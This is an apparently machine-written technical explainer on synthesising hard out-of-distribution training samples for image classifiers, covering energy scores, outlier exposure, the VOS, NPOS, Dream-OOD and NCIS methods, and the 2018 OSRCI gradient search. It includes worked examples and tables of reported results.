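# Generating hard out-of-distribution training samples by gradient ascent in latent space

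## Out-of-distribution detection, energy scores and latent gradients

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from its training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that do not come from the same distribution as those images when the classifier is in use. Usually, these inputs show something from a class outside the list. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs should label a new image of a cat and reject an image of an aeroplane.

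One way to teach a classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs is to train it on examples of them. Such examples are difficult to collect, so some researchers generate them. A family of methods dating back to 2018 represents an ID example as a vector, then moves the vector step by step along a gradient (the direction in which some quantity rises fastest) until a score indicates that the result is no longer ID. The result is used in training as a synthetic outlier. Researchers want these outliers to be hard, meaning that the current model has trouble telling them from ID data, because they expect easy outliers such as random noise to add little.

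### Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar inputs

For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes K real numbers, the logits f₁, …, f_K, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The probabilities add up to 1, and the largest of them is the classifier's confidence. There is no probability for "none of these", so a cat-dog classifier shown an aeroplane has to divide all the probability between cat and dog. The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. For example, logits of (5, 1, 0) give probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.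 They also found that, although the absolute value of the confidence can be misleading, it tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, so a simple threshold on it already makes a usable detector.

Detectors are commonly evaluated by FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores as more ID-like than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR95 values are not always comparable across papers, because *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) instead defines FPR95 as the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

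The training loss is a deeper cause of the problem than the softmax formula. It penalises only confusion among the known classes, so a network needs only the features that separate those classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a cat-dog classifier may therefore label an aeroplane with confidence if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes) and tested it on dogs. The network's internal representations of dogs and cats overlapped so heavily that a detector measuring distance from the training data reached an AUROC of 53.7%.

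*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t), can give high confidence to inputs very far from the training data. Such a network is piecewise affine with finitely many pieces. If one multiplies an input by an ever larger factor, the input eventually stays inside a single piece, where every logit changes linearly with the factor. Under a mild condition, one logit then exceeds all the others by an ever larger margin, and the confidence tends to 1. Pixel values have fixed bounds, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Confidence on real images was less extreme but still high. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), against 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images.

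### Outlier exposure, and the case for making outliers

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give low confidence, or a separate label, to a supplied set of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues add a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

loss = mean over ID pairs (x, y) of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · mean over outliers x′ of [−(1/K) Σ_i log p_i(x′)]

The second term is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K, so it pushes the classifier towards even probabilities on outliers. With λ = 0.5, they fine-tuned trained networks for ten epochs, using a large set of images scraped from the web as outliers. By their way of counting, the average FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers, so the benefit carried over to kinds of input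 absent from training.

Training on outliers did not always improve detection of new ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. More varied outliers helped up to a point. When they raised the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30, a precision-recall measure of detection rose from 78.5% to 85.1%, but it barely changed beyond 50 classes.

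Hendrycks and colleagues also tried synthetic outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. On CIFAR-10, the GAN outliers raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% but worsened FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then brought AUROC to 97.2% and FPR95 to 11.8%. This is a poor early result for synthetic outliers, but the generator was an early design that they considered too unstable for their larger images, so the result does not show what better generators can do.

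Their evidence on hard outliers was also mixed. In text experiments, making the outliers look more like the in-distribution data improved detection considerably, because it removed giveaway cues. Giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of noise-like ones.

A collected set of real outliers covers only what its collectors thought of or happened to scrape. *BootOOD* (2025) lists coverage gaps and domain mismatch among the problems, and adds that even a carefully chosen set may miss the fine distinctions needed in near-OOD cases, where the unfamiliar inputs closely resemble the known classes. A web scrape, for example, is unlikely to contain many images that closely resemble a particular dataset of bird species or skin lesions without belonging to its classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution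 Detection* (2025) describes synthesis as an option when no suitable set exists. A generator needs only the ID data, and as Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, it can be an existing pre-trained model.

Training on synthetic outliers may share the drawbacks of outlier exposure. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with real outliers and found that its accuracy dropped by over 10% on images of the known classes in an altered style or quality. The training had also made the network uncertain about inputs that it should still classify. Outliers close to the known classes could plausibly cause a larger drop.

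Li and colleagues also tested a separate "unseen" class. Their network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. A training outlier seems to help the network reject mainly similar inputs, which is perhaps the best argument for deliberately placing outliers near the classes that need protection.

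### The energy score

Placing them deliberately requires a number that says how ID-like a point is. Many of the methods use the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for softmax confidence:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_i exp(f_i / T)

An input with higher energy is less like ID data. The temperature T is a scaling constant, usually set to 1 because Liu and colleagues found that higher values made detection worse. At T = 1, logits of (5, 1, 0) give an energy of about −5.02, and logits of (1, 1, 0) give about −1.86. In the first example, the largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly minus that logit.

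Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 100 to each of the logits (5, 1, 0) leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 100, to −105.02. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD test sets, using energy instead of confidence cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0% without retraining. The average AUROC rose only slightly, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the sets, textures and house numbers.

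Liu and colleagues describe the energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because exp(−E) can be read as an unnormalised density. This reading deserves little weight, because ordinary training depends on the logits only through softmax. Adding any function c(x) to all the logits of an input would leave the loss unchanged but shift the energy by −c(x). Trained networks tend to assign low energy to ID data, but the training loss does not guarantee it. Energy also does not solve the ReLU problem, since it falls without limit along a ray where the largest logit keeps growing.

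Some classes also get systematically larger logits than others, which distorts the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average ID logit before computing the energy. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for logit-based scores, including energy.

The score also works as a training target. Liu and colleagues replace the uniform-probability term of outlier exposure with

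L_energy = mean over ID inputs of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)]² + mean over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x′))]²

The first part penalises ID inputs whose energy is above a margin m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below a margin m_out. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, according to the paper's appendix (the main text appears to swap the names when listing the candidate values). With the same outliers and training settings, FPR95 was 3.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for the original form of outlier exposure, and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.1%.

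*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes another version of this loss, which passes the energy through a small learned function that outputs the probability of being ID. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that under Liu and colleagues' loss, the ideal energy changes linearly from m_out to m_in as the probability that x is ID, rather than a training outlier, goes from 0 to 1. In the ideal case, then, the energy trained with their loss also discriminates between ID data and the training outliers, so the choice of outliers determines where the boundary lies.

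### Moving a point uphill

Gradient searches commonly use one of two spaces. The first is the latent space of a generative model, whose decoder turns a vector, called a latent code, into an image. A GAN's generator is a decoder in this sense. An encoder does the reverse, finding a code for a given image. The second is the classifier's feature space, which contains its internal vectors, usually those from the layer just before the logits. A point in this space has logits, and therefore an energy, but there may be no decoder to turn it into an image.

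Whichever the space, the search starts from a seed, the code or feature vector of an ID example, and repeats the update

z := z + a · ∇S(z)

where a is the step size and S is a score that rises as the point becomes less ID-like. In a latent space, computing S means decoding z into an image, running the classifier on the image and scoring the logits; backpropagation carries the gradient back through both networks to z. In feature space the decoder drops out. When some stopping rule applies, the point, or the image decoded from it, joins the training set as an outlier. An adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model errs although its true class is unchanged, comes from much the same kind of gradient, so the recipe alone cannot show that the new point has left its class.

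Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that many GAN-based detectors rely on the assumption that a GAN trained only on normal data has a latent code for every normal image and none for an abnormal one. If this held strictly, searching the latent space of such a GAN could never produce an outlier. The first latent-gradient method, which the survey calls OSRCI, searches for outliers in this kind of space, so it can work only if the assumption fails somewhere between the classes.

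Sign conventions vary from paper to paper. Some methods descend a loss where others ascend a score, and *FodFoM* (2024) uses "Energy score" for −E, so larger values mean more ID-like. Below, "uphill" always means towards less ID-like. Botschen and colleagues move synthetic outliers downhill, lowering their energy, which makes them harder to reject.

### Two objectives and their gradients

The two usual choices for S are the energy and the classification loss. Their gradients look alike on paper and lead to different places.

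Take the energy at T = 1. Differentiating with respect to one logit gives

∂E/∂f_i = −exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j) = −p_i

A gradient ascent step on the energy, taken directly on the logits, therefore lowers every known-class logit in proportion to its softmax probability, so the leading class's logit falls the most. For a point z, the chain rule gives ∇E(z) = −Σ_i p_i ∇f_i(z), which combines the negative logit gradients of all the classes, each weighted by the class's probability. In a real network, the logits all depend on the same coordinates of z, so a step that lowers the leading logit can raise another.

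The classification loss for a seed of class y is L = −log p_y = −f_y + log Σ_j exp(f_j). Its derivatives are

∂L/∂f_y = −(1 − p_y), and ∂L/∂f_j = p_j for every other class j

A gradient ascent step on the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits lowers the true class's logit f_y and raises the others, and these changes sum to zero. Since log Σ_j exp(f_j) = −E, where E is the energy, the loss equals −f_y − E. Ascending the loss therefore also pushes towards lower energy, which works against the first objective.

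For a small loss-ascent step on the logits, substituting the derivatives gives a change in energy of a · Σ_{j≠y} p_j (p_y − p_j). Energy therefore rises as long as the true class y is more probable than every other class, because every term is then positive. If another class becomes more probable than y, its term turns negative.

### A worked example with two logits

Suppose there are two classes and the logits are the coordinates of the point, f₁ = z₁ and f₂ = z₂. Both searches start at the seed (3, 0), which the classifier assigns to class 1 with high confidence. The table shows how they proceed.

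| Point (z₁, z₂) | How the search gets there | Energy | Probability of class 1 | Loss for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Seed | −3.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (2.05, −0.05) | Energy ascent, one step with a = 1 | −2.16 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| (−3.49, −3.51) | Energy ascent, small steps with sizes adding up to 10 | 2.81 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | Loss ascent, at the class boundary | −2.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
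| (0, 3) | Loss ascent, continued past the boundary | −3.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Energy ascent lowers both coordinates at every step because both derivatives are always negative. The point moves towards the diagonal where the classes are equally probable and continues down it indefinitely, while the energy grows without limit. Nothing on this path marks where class 1 ends and the out-of-distribution region begins. A real decoder or a bounded feature space may stop the movement, but the objective has no stopping point, so the method must also set a number of steps, an energy threshold or a limit on distance.

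Loss ascent, by contrast, lowers z₁ and raises z₂ by the same amount, so the point stays on the line z₁ + z₂ = 3. Energy rises from −3.05 to a maximum of −2.19 at the boundary (1.5, 1.5), which a single large step of energy ascent exceeds. If the search continues, the energy falls back to −3.05 at (0, 3). The loss is higher there than anywhere earlier on the path, but the point is as typical of class 2 as the seed was of class 1. Training on this false outlier would teach the classifier to reject a valid member of a known class.

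This mistake is easy to make because the point moves slowly at first and faster later. At the seed, the loss gradient is only about 0.05 in each coordinate because the classifier is almost certain of the label. With small steps, the step sizes have to add up to about 11 before the point reaches the boundary, but only about 2 more take it to (0, 3). A fixed number of steps that works for one seed can therefore leave a seed the classifier is more certain about well inside its own class, and take one it is less certain about deep into the next.

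## The alternative without gradients: random outliers in latent space

Estimating where the ID features lie and drawing random points from the sparse parts of that region is simpler than a gradient search, which needs a score to increase and a rule for when to stop. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 established this approach, and gradient methods are usually presented as improvements on them.

### VOS: rare draws from a fitted Gaussian

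Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. VOS stands for virtual outlier synthesis, and the outliers are virtual because they exist only as feature vectors. For each class k, the method computes the mean μ_k of the class's features, along with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. Both estimates are updated during training from a queue of 1,000 examples per class. The density of a feature vector v is then

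p(v | k) ∝ exp(−½ (v − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_k))

The sampling rule is to draw 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian and keep the one with the lowest density.

Keeping only the rarest draws is a fairly weak filter in many dimensions. With 512 features, a typical draw lies about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean (measured with Σ), and the rarest of 10,000 lies at about 25.4, only 12% further out. If the Gaussian fitted perfectly, the kept vectors would be unusual members of the class. They should therefore be hard outliers, but some may actually belong to the class.

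The training loss is the variant of the energy loss with a small learned function, here called φ:

L = mean over outliers v of [−log(1 − q(v))] + mean over ID inputs x of [−log q(x)], where q = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

Here q is the estimated probability of being ID. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus this loss times a weight. Unlike the energy loss of Liu and colleagues, this loss has no margins to tune. When Du and colleagues used that energy loss instead, FPR95 rose from 44.3% to 54.3% on a dataset of driving scenes.

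The main experiments were on object detection, where a model has to locate objects in a photograph as well as label them. The model was trained on PASCAL-VOC, which covers twenty kinds of everyday object, and the OOD test used unfamiliar objects from the MS-COCO dataset. Compared with the energy score without outlier training, training with virtual outliers lowered FPR95 from 56.9% to 47.5% and raised AUROC from 83.7% to 88.7%. Outlier exposure with real images reached an AUROC of 90.2%, so virtual outliers achieved most of the improvement that real images did. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, average FPR95 fell from 33.0% to 24.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

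Du and colleagues also tried other kinds of outlier while keeping the rest of the PASCAL-VOC set-up fixed. Pure Gaussian noise, unrelated to any ID feature, gave an AUROC of 86.0%, not far below VOS. Adding random noise to ID features gave only 68.0%, and training that noise to push the result away from the ID features gave 66.7%. The trained noise is a crude precursor of gradient search, but both kinds of added noise did so badly that its slightly lower score is little evidence about better-designed searches.

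### NPOS: noise around isolated features

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, object that real features may not form Gaussian clusters. Their method, NPOS, measures sparseness directly. It scales all training features to unit length and computes, for each one, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance suggests that the feature sits at the edge of the ID data. The method takes the most isolated features as seeds and draws several candidates around each:

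v = h(x) + σε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian

where h(x) is the seed's feature vector and σ sets the size of the noise. From each group it keeps the candidate furthest from its k-th nearest ID neighbour.

In the theory behind NPOS, a candidate is accepted only if the estimated ID density at that point is below a threshold. The practical rule has no threshold and keeps one candidate per seed, even if all of that seed's candidates lie among ID features. *OVOR* (2024), which applies NPOS to a model that learns new classes over time, warns that some of these "outliers" lie within the training samples.

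NPOS combines two losses. The first is an ID-or-outlier loss like the one in VOS, except that φ receives the feature vector instead of its energy. The second is a classification loss that pulls each feature towards a prototype vector for its class. In the main experiments, the prototypes are CLIP text embeddings of the class names. CLIP is a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

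Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet-100, a hundred classes taken from ImageNet. Average FPR95 was 5.8%, against 19.2% for VOS and 41.9% for ordinary fine-tuning with softmax confidence. They also trained VOS with the prototype loss and NPOS without it, which helps to separate the effect of the sampling rule from that of the loss:

| Average FPR95 on ImageNet-100 | Ordinary cross-entropy | Prototype loss |
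|---|---|---|
| VOS sampling | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| NPOS sampling | 17.9% | 5.8% |

The NPOS sampling rule improves results by about nine percentage points with the prototype loss and about one with ordinary cross-entropy, although the two methods may also use different detection scores in the cross-entropy comparison. Dropping the Gaussian assumption seems to help mainly when the classes already form tight clusters. On the full ImageNet-1K, the advantage over VOS with the prototype loss shrank to 3.4 points (37.9% against 41.3%), and AUROC was nearly equal (91.22% and 91.19%).

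### Dream-OOD: decoding the draws into images

People cannot tell by looking at a feature vector whether it belongs to a class. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore turns sampled vectors into images with Stable Diffusion, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, guided by an embedding of a text prompt. The paper's method, Dream-OOD, replaces the class name's embedding in the prompt with a vector slightly outside the class. Finding such a vector first requires image features in the same space as the embeddings of class names.

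They get these features by training an image encoder h with the following loss:

L_align = mean over ID pairs (x, y) of [−log( exp(T(y)·z / t) / Σ_j exp(T(j)·z / t) )]

Here z is the image's feature vector h(x), scaled to unit length, and T(j) is the embedding of the name of class j from Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The text encoder stays fixed. This is ordinary cross-entropy, except that the weights of the last layer are the embeddings of the class names and never change. Before the rescaling of z, a gradient descent step on this loss moves z in the direction

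T(y) − Σ_j p_j T(j)

where p_j is the softmax probability of class j. The feature of a jellyfish photograph moves towards the embedding of "jellyfish" and away from the names that the encoder currently confuses it with. The temperature t, set to 0.1, makes small differences in similarity count. If z has a similarity of 0.8 to the right name and 0.6 to the only other one, the right class gets a probability of 0.88, whereas at t = 1 it would get 0.55.

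The loss also corresponds to a statistical model in which each class's features are spread over the unit sphere with density proportional to exp(κ μ_c·z), where μ_c is the class centre and κ sets how tightly the features cluster. This is the von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a round Gaussian on a sphere. If all classes are equally common and have the same κ, the probability of class c given z is exactly the softmax in the loss, with κ = 1/t and the name embeddings as centres. Training therefore encourages features to form compact clusters around these embeddings. Several later methods reuse this text-aligned space, including BOOD (2025), which replaces the random draw with gradient steps across a class boundary.

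Like NPOS, Dream-OOD then adds noise to isolated features and favors the most distant candidates. It rescales each chosen vector to the length of the original name embedding and inserts it into the prompt, from which Stable Diffusion generates an image. Du and colleagues made 1,000 images per class and trained a classifier on them with the energy-based loss from VOS. Image outliers can plausibly teach the network more than virtual outliers, because they pass through the whole classifier instead of entering after the feature layers.

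The table gives the average FPR95 from their paper, where every classifier is a ResNet-34. These figures are not comparable with the CLIP results above.

| Training | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 48.7% | 80.2% |
| VOS | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 46.7% |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 40.3% |

Dream-OOD has the better averages, but NPOS did much better on some test sets. With ImageNet-100 as the ID data, NPOS accepted 9.0% of texture images and Dream-OOD accepted 54.0%. With CIFAR-100, NPOS accepted 11.1% of house numbers and Dream-OOD accepted 58.8%.

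Du and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing the vector to decode. Using the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100 gave an AUROC of 87.8% on ImageNet-100, compared with 92.0% for Dream-OOD. Images made from points near the ID data were therefore more useful than images of other real classes, which is good evidence that hard outliers help. The researchers also compared adding random noise to the name embeddings with adding noise trained to move away from the ID features. Trained noise gave a higher AUROC on ImageNet-100 (91.5% compared with 89.9%) but a lower one on CIFAR-100 (87.7% compared with 88.8%).

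### Refining the draw inside the diffusion model

Generating 100,000 images takes time, so *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (Gao, He and Pu, 2024) skips the last step of Stable Diffusion, which decodes a compressed representation into pixels. The method adds Gaussian noise to isolated features from a pre-trained network, uses the results to guide Stable Diffusion, and averages each compressed representation into a vector for training. Generating the outliers takes half an hour, because there are only 300, and training takes another 8.7 hours. The paper reports that Dream-OOD needs about 27 hours in total on CIFAR-100 and VOS needs 12.6.

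The benefit of these outliers is doubtful. The full method lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 55.8% to 51.3% over three runs, but it also trains the classifier to imitate a larger network, and that imitation alone gave 51.5%. Using the outliers without imitation gave 55.9%, no better than ordinary training. The full method reached 47.0% in its best run, so the outliers may sometimes help, but the results varied too much between runs to tell.

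Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise a more basic objection to Dream-OOD. Its encoder learns to match class names, but the training doesn't check the images that Stable Diffusion generates from the encoder's vectors. A vector that is ID in the encoder's latent space may therefore produce an image outside the class, and an outlier vector may produce an image inside it. They also see no evidence that prompt embeddings form the round clusters the loss assumes.

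Their method, NCIS, finds an embedding for each training image by asking Stable Diffusion itself. It starts from the embedding of the class name and takes three gradient steps that make the model better at reconstructing the image from noise. The gradients serve only to locate the ID data, and the outliers still come from random draws. To model the embeddings of a class, Doorenbos and colleagues train an invertible network f that maps them to a space where some coordinates stay close to zero for every member of the class. These coordinates act as rules that ID examples obey. The network preserves volume, so it cannot satisfy the training objective by shrinking everything to a point, and densities carry over unchanged:

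p(e | y) = p(f(e, y) | y)

The method fits a Gaussian in the new space, adds a small constant λ to its variances, and keeps low-density draws. λ is negligible compared with the variance of coordinates that vary freely, but large compared with that of coordinates that stay near zero, so the draws tend to violate the constraints that define the class. The inverse of f maps each draw back to a prompt embedding, and Stable Diffusion turns it into an image. For the class "leopard", one example in the paper is a boot with a leopard print.

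NCIS reduced average FPR95 from Dream-OOD's 40.3% to 10.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 38.8% to 33.9% on ImageNet-100. Much of the CIFAR-100 gain had nothing to do with where the outliers came from. Doorenbos and colleagues changed one component at a time, using 6,400 outliers:

| Change, applied on top of the previous ones | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Dream-OOD embeddings, NPOS sampling, nearest-neighbour resizing of images | 48.8% |
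| Bilinear resizing | 33.5% |
| Linear model of each class's rules | 29.5% |
| Embeddings from Stable Diffusion | 20.2% |
| Invertible network instead of the linear model | 18.6% |
| Random mix of both resizing methods | 12.8% |

The two resizing changes account for 21 of the 36 percentage points. Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that detectors respond more to low-level image statistics than to content, which is a serious problem for any comparison between image outliers. Among the other changes, the better embeddings helped most (9.3 points) and the invertible network added only 1.6, so on this benchmark at least, the choice of space mattered more than a flexible model of the distribution within it.

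### Where random draws fall short, and where they help

A low-density point can still be far from the decision boundary. In the earlier example with two logits as coordinates, suppose the features of class 1 form a round Gaussian centred on (3, 0). The points (1, 0) and (5, 0) are equally far from the centre and equally unlikely, so density alone cannot distinguish them. But (1, 0) has an energy of −1.31 and a class 1 probability of 0.73, so it is closer to class 2 than the centre is. The point (5, 0) has an energy of −5.01 and a class 1 probability of 0.99, so it looks more ID-like to the classifier than the centre, whose energy is −3.05.

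Random steps are also inefficient in high dimensions. If the logits are linear in the features, K logits depend on at most K directions. With 10 classes and 512 dimensions, a random step has, on average, only about 2% of its squared length in those directions, and the rest does not change the energy. The gradient of the energy, by contrast, lies entirely within those directions. The 2% figure assumes equally strong noise in all directions, so it does not apply exactly to VOS, whose noise follows the spread of the features. The problem matters less for NPOS, where the outlier loss depends on the whole vector, and for decoded images, where any direction might change the picture.

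Still, the point (5, 0) also shows why random draws can be useful. If it really is an outlier, the classifier is badly wrong about it, which makes it a valuable training sample. Energy ascent from (3, 0) moves in the opposite direction and would never reach it, but a random draw could, because it does not depend on the classifier's output. For the same reason, a random draw is unlikely to find the rare directions in which a tiny, meaningless change produces a large change in the score, whereas a gradient search targets them.

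Random sampling also gives more variety, because repeated draws around one seed produce different outliers, while a deterministic search from that seed always ends at the same point. HamOS, a later feature-space method, combines gradients with randomness partly to keep this variety. Random sampling can also take little compute. Training on ImageNet-100 took Tao and colleagues about 30 minutes with either VOS or NPOS. The saving largely disappears when a method generates images. Dream-OOD spends most of its time on training and image generation, and NCIS needed about 13 hours on eight A100 processors just to embed the CIFAR-100 training set, so replacing a random draw with a few gradient steps may add comparatively little time.

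## Lowering a classifier's confidence through a GAN's latent code, 2018

Gradient search for outliers is older than the random-draw methods. Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) used it in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* for open-set recognition, where a classifier must label images of known classes and reject images of unknown ones. Later papers call the method OSRCI.

The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactual statements. To judge whether kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails, Lewis considers situations that resemble the actual one as closely as the missing tails allow. Neal and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. They look for an image that belongs to no known class but is as similar as possible to a given training image, measuring similarity by the distance between latent codes.

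### The encoder, the generator and the critic

The method trains an encoder E, which gives an image x the latent code E(x), together with a generator G. (E is the paper's letter for the encoder and has nothing to do with energy.) A critic D, which plays the part of the GAN's discriminator, gives each image a number. Training pushes this number up for real images and down for reconstructions:

L_D = Σ_x [D(G(E(x))) − D(x)] + P(D)

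L_G = Σ_x [‖x − G(E(x))‖₁ − D(G(E(x)))]

The encoder and generator minimise L_G, which combines the pixel difference between an image and its reconstruction with a term that rewards reconstructions the critic rates as real. The penalty P(D) stops the critic's output from changing too abruptly between similar images. Neal and colleagues added the reconstruction loss because an ordinary GAN loss penalises every image outside the training distribution, and because GANs often produce only a few kinds of image.

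As written, these losses involve only the codes of training images, so they don't directly determine what the generator should produce from the codes between and around them. The generator could therefore produce outliers from those codes, but this also weakens the paper's claim that the generator keeps the search among realistic images. Neal and colleagues also train an ordinary classifier C with K logits, one for each known class.

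### The search objective

The search picks a random training image x as the seed, starts at z = E(x) and takes a fixed number of gradient descent steps on

‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ_i exp C_i(G(z)))

where C_i(G(z)) is the logit of class i for the decoded image. The generator then decodes the final z, and the resulting image joins the training set with the label "unknown".

To see where the second term comes from, imagine that the classifier has an extra "unknown" class whose logit is always 0. Its softmax probability is

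P(unknown) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + Σ_i exp C_i) = 1 / (1 + Σ_i exp C_i)

and minus the log of this is the second term. Now let u be the energy of the decoded image at T = 1, so u = −log Σ_i exp C_i. The second term becomes

log(1 + exp(−u))

This falls whenever u rises, so minimising it raises the energy. Neal and colleagues therefore searched for high-energy images two years before Liu and colleagues proposed energy as a score for OOD detection.

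The derivative of the second term with respect to the energy u is −1 / (1 + exp(u)), which is about −0.99 at u = −5, −0.5 at 0 and −0.007 at 5. The push toward higher energy therefore weakens as the energy rises, whereas plain energy ascent never stops. The search also starts quickly from a confident seed, unlike ascent on the classification loss.

The choice of 0 as the reference is rather arbitrary, because ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the logits. The same seed could therefore end up in different places under two classifiers with identical predictions. Neal and colleagues describe the goal as low confidence, but the objective measures something slightly different. Logits of (−5, −10) give a softmax confidence of 0.99 but a second term of only 0.007, while logits of (1, 1, 0) give a confidence of 0.42 and a second term of 2.01.

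### How the first term holds the image near its seed

The gradient of ‖z − E(x)‖² is 2(z − E(x)), so the pull back towards the seed grows with distance, like the pull of a spring. There is also a simple limit on how far the search can go. At the seed, the objective equals log(1 + exp(−u₀)), where u₀ is the seed's energy. If the steps are small enough that the objective never rises, then

‖z − E(x)‖² ≤ log(1 + exp(−u₀))

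A seed with an energy of −10, for example, can move at most about 3.2 units in latent space.

The effect of this distance on the image depends on the decoder. In the earlier two-logit example, the seed had logits (3, 0). The table shows where the search settles if the logits equal the latent coordinates and if they are ten times as large.

| Logits | Final logits | Final energy | P(unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
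| Equal to the latent coordinates | (2.57, −0.03) | −2.64 | 0.07 |
| Ten times the latent coordinates | (−2.11, −2.74) | 1.68 | 0.84 |

In the first case, the point barely moves and still looks like class 1. In the second, a short move in latent space changes the logits completely. The method labels both results "unknown" because it doesn't check whether the image has left its class. A weight on the distance term could adjust the balance, but the published objective has none. The simplified demonstration code for *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* takes 100 steps of size 0.01 and rescales codes to unit length, so its results are always within a distance of 2 from their seeds.

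Random seeds make this problem worse because many will be typical members of their class and have to move far in latent space. Neal and colleagues left choosing better seeds to future work, and NPOS later started from isolated examples.

### Retraining with an "unknown" class

Neal and colleagues generate 6,400 images this way and train a classifier with K + 1 classes, starting from the weights of C. The logit of the extra class stays fixed at 0.

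For a known image of class y, the new classification loss splits into two parts:

−log [exp(f_y) / (1 + Σ_j exp(f_j))] = −log p_y + log(1 + exp(u))

Here p_y is the softmax probability among the K known classes. For a synthetic outlier, the loss is log(1 + exp(−u)). Training with the extra class is therefore the same as ordinary classification plus a term that lowers the energy of known images and raises the energy of outliers. Apart from the relative weights, this is the VOS loss with the learned function φ replaced by the energy itself.

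The outlier loss is also the second term of the search objective. The search changes the image to reduce this loss, and training then changes the classifier to reduce it further. So the second term makes the outliers easier for the current classifier, and only the distance term keeps them hard. In the table above, the outlier that left its class has a loss of 0.17 and the one that stayed has a loss of 2.7, so the false outlier would probably influence training more than the true one.

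For the open-set test, Neal and colleagues don't use P(unknown) alone. They subtract the highest probability of any known class from it.

### Small gains in 2018

Each run on CIFAR-10, SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST used 6 random classes as known and the other 4 as unknown. For CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the classifier learned 4 non-animal classes from CIFAR-10 and had to reject 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs, had 20 known and 180 unknown classes. All results are averages over five random splits.

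| AUROC | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | Latent interpolation | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| SVHN | 88.6% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
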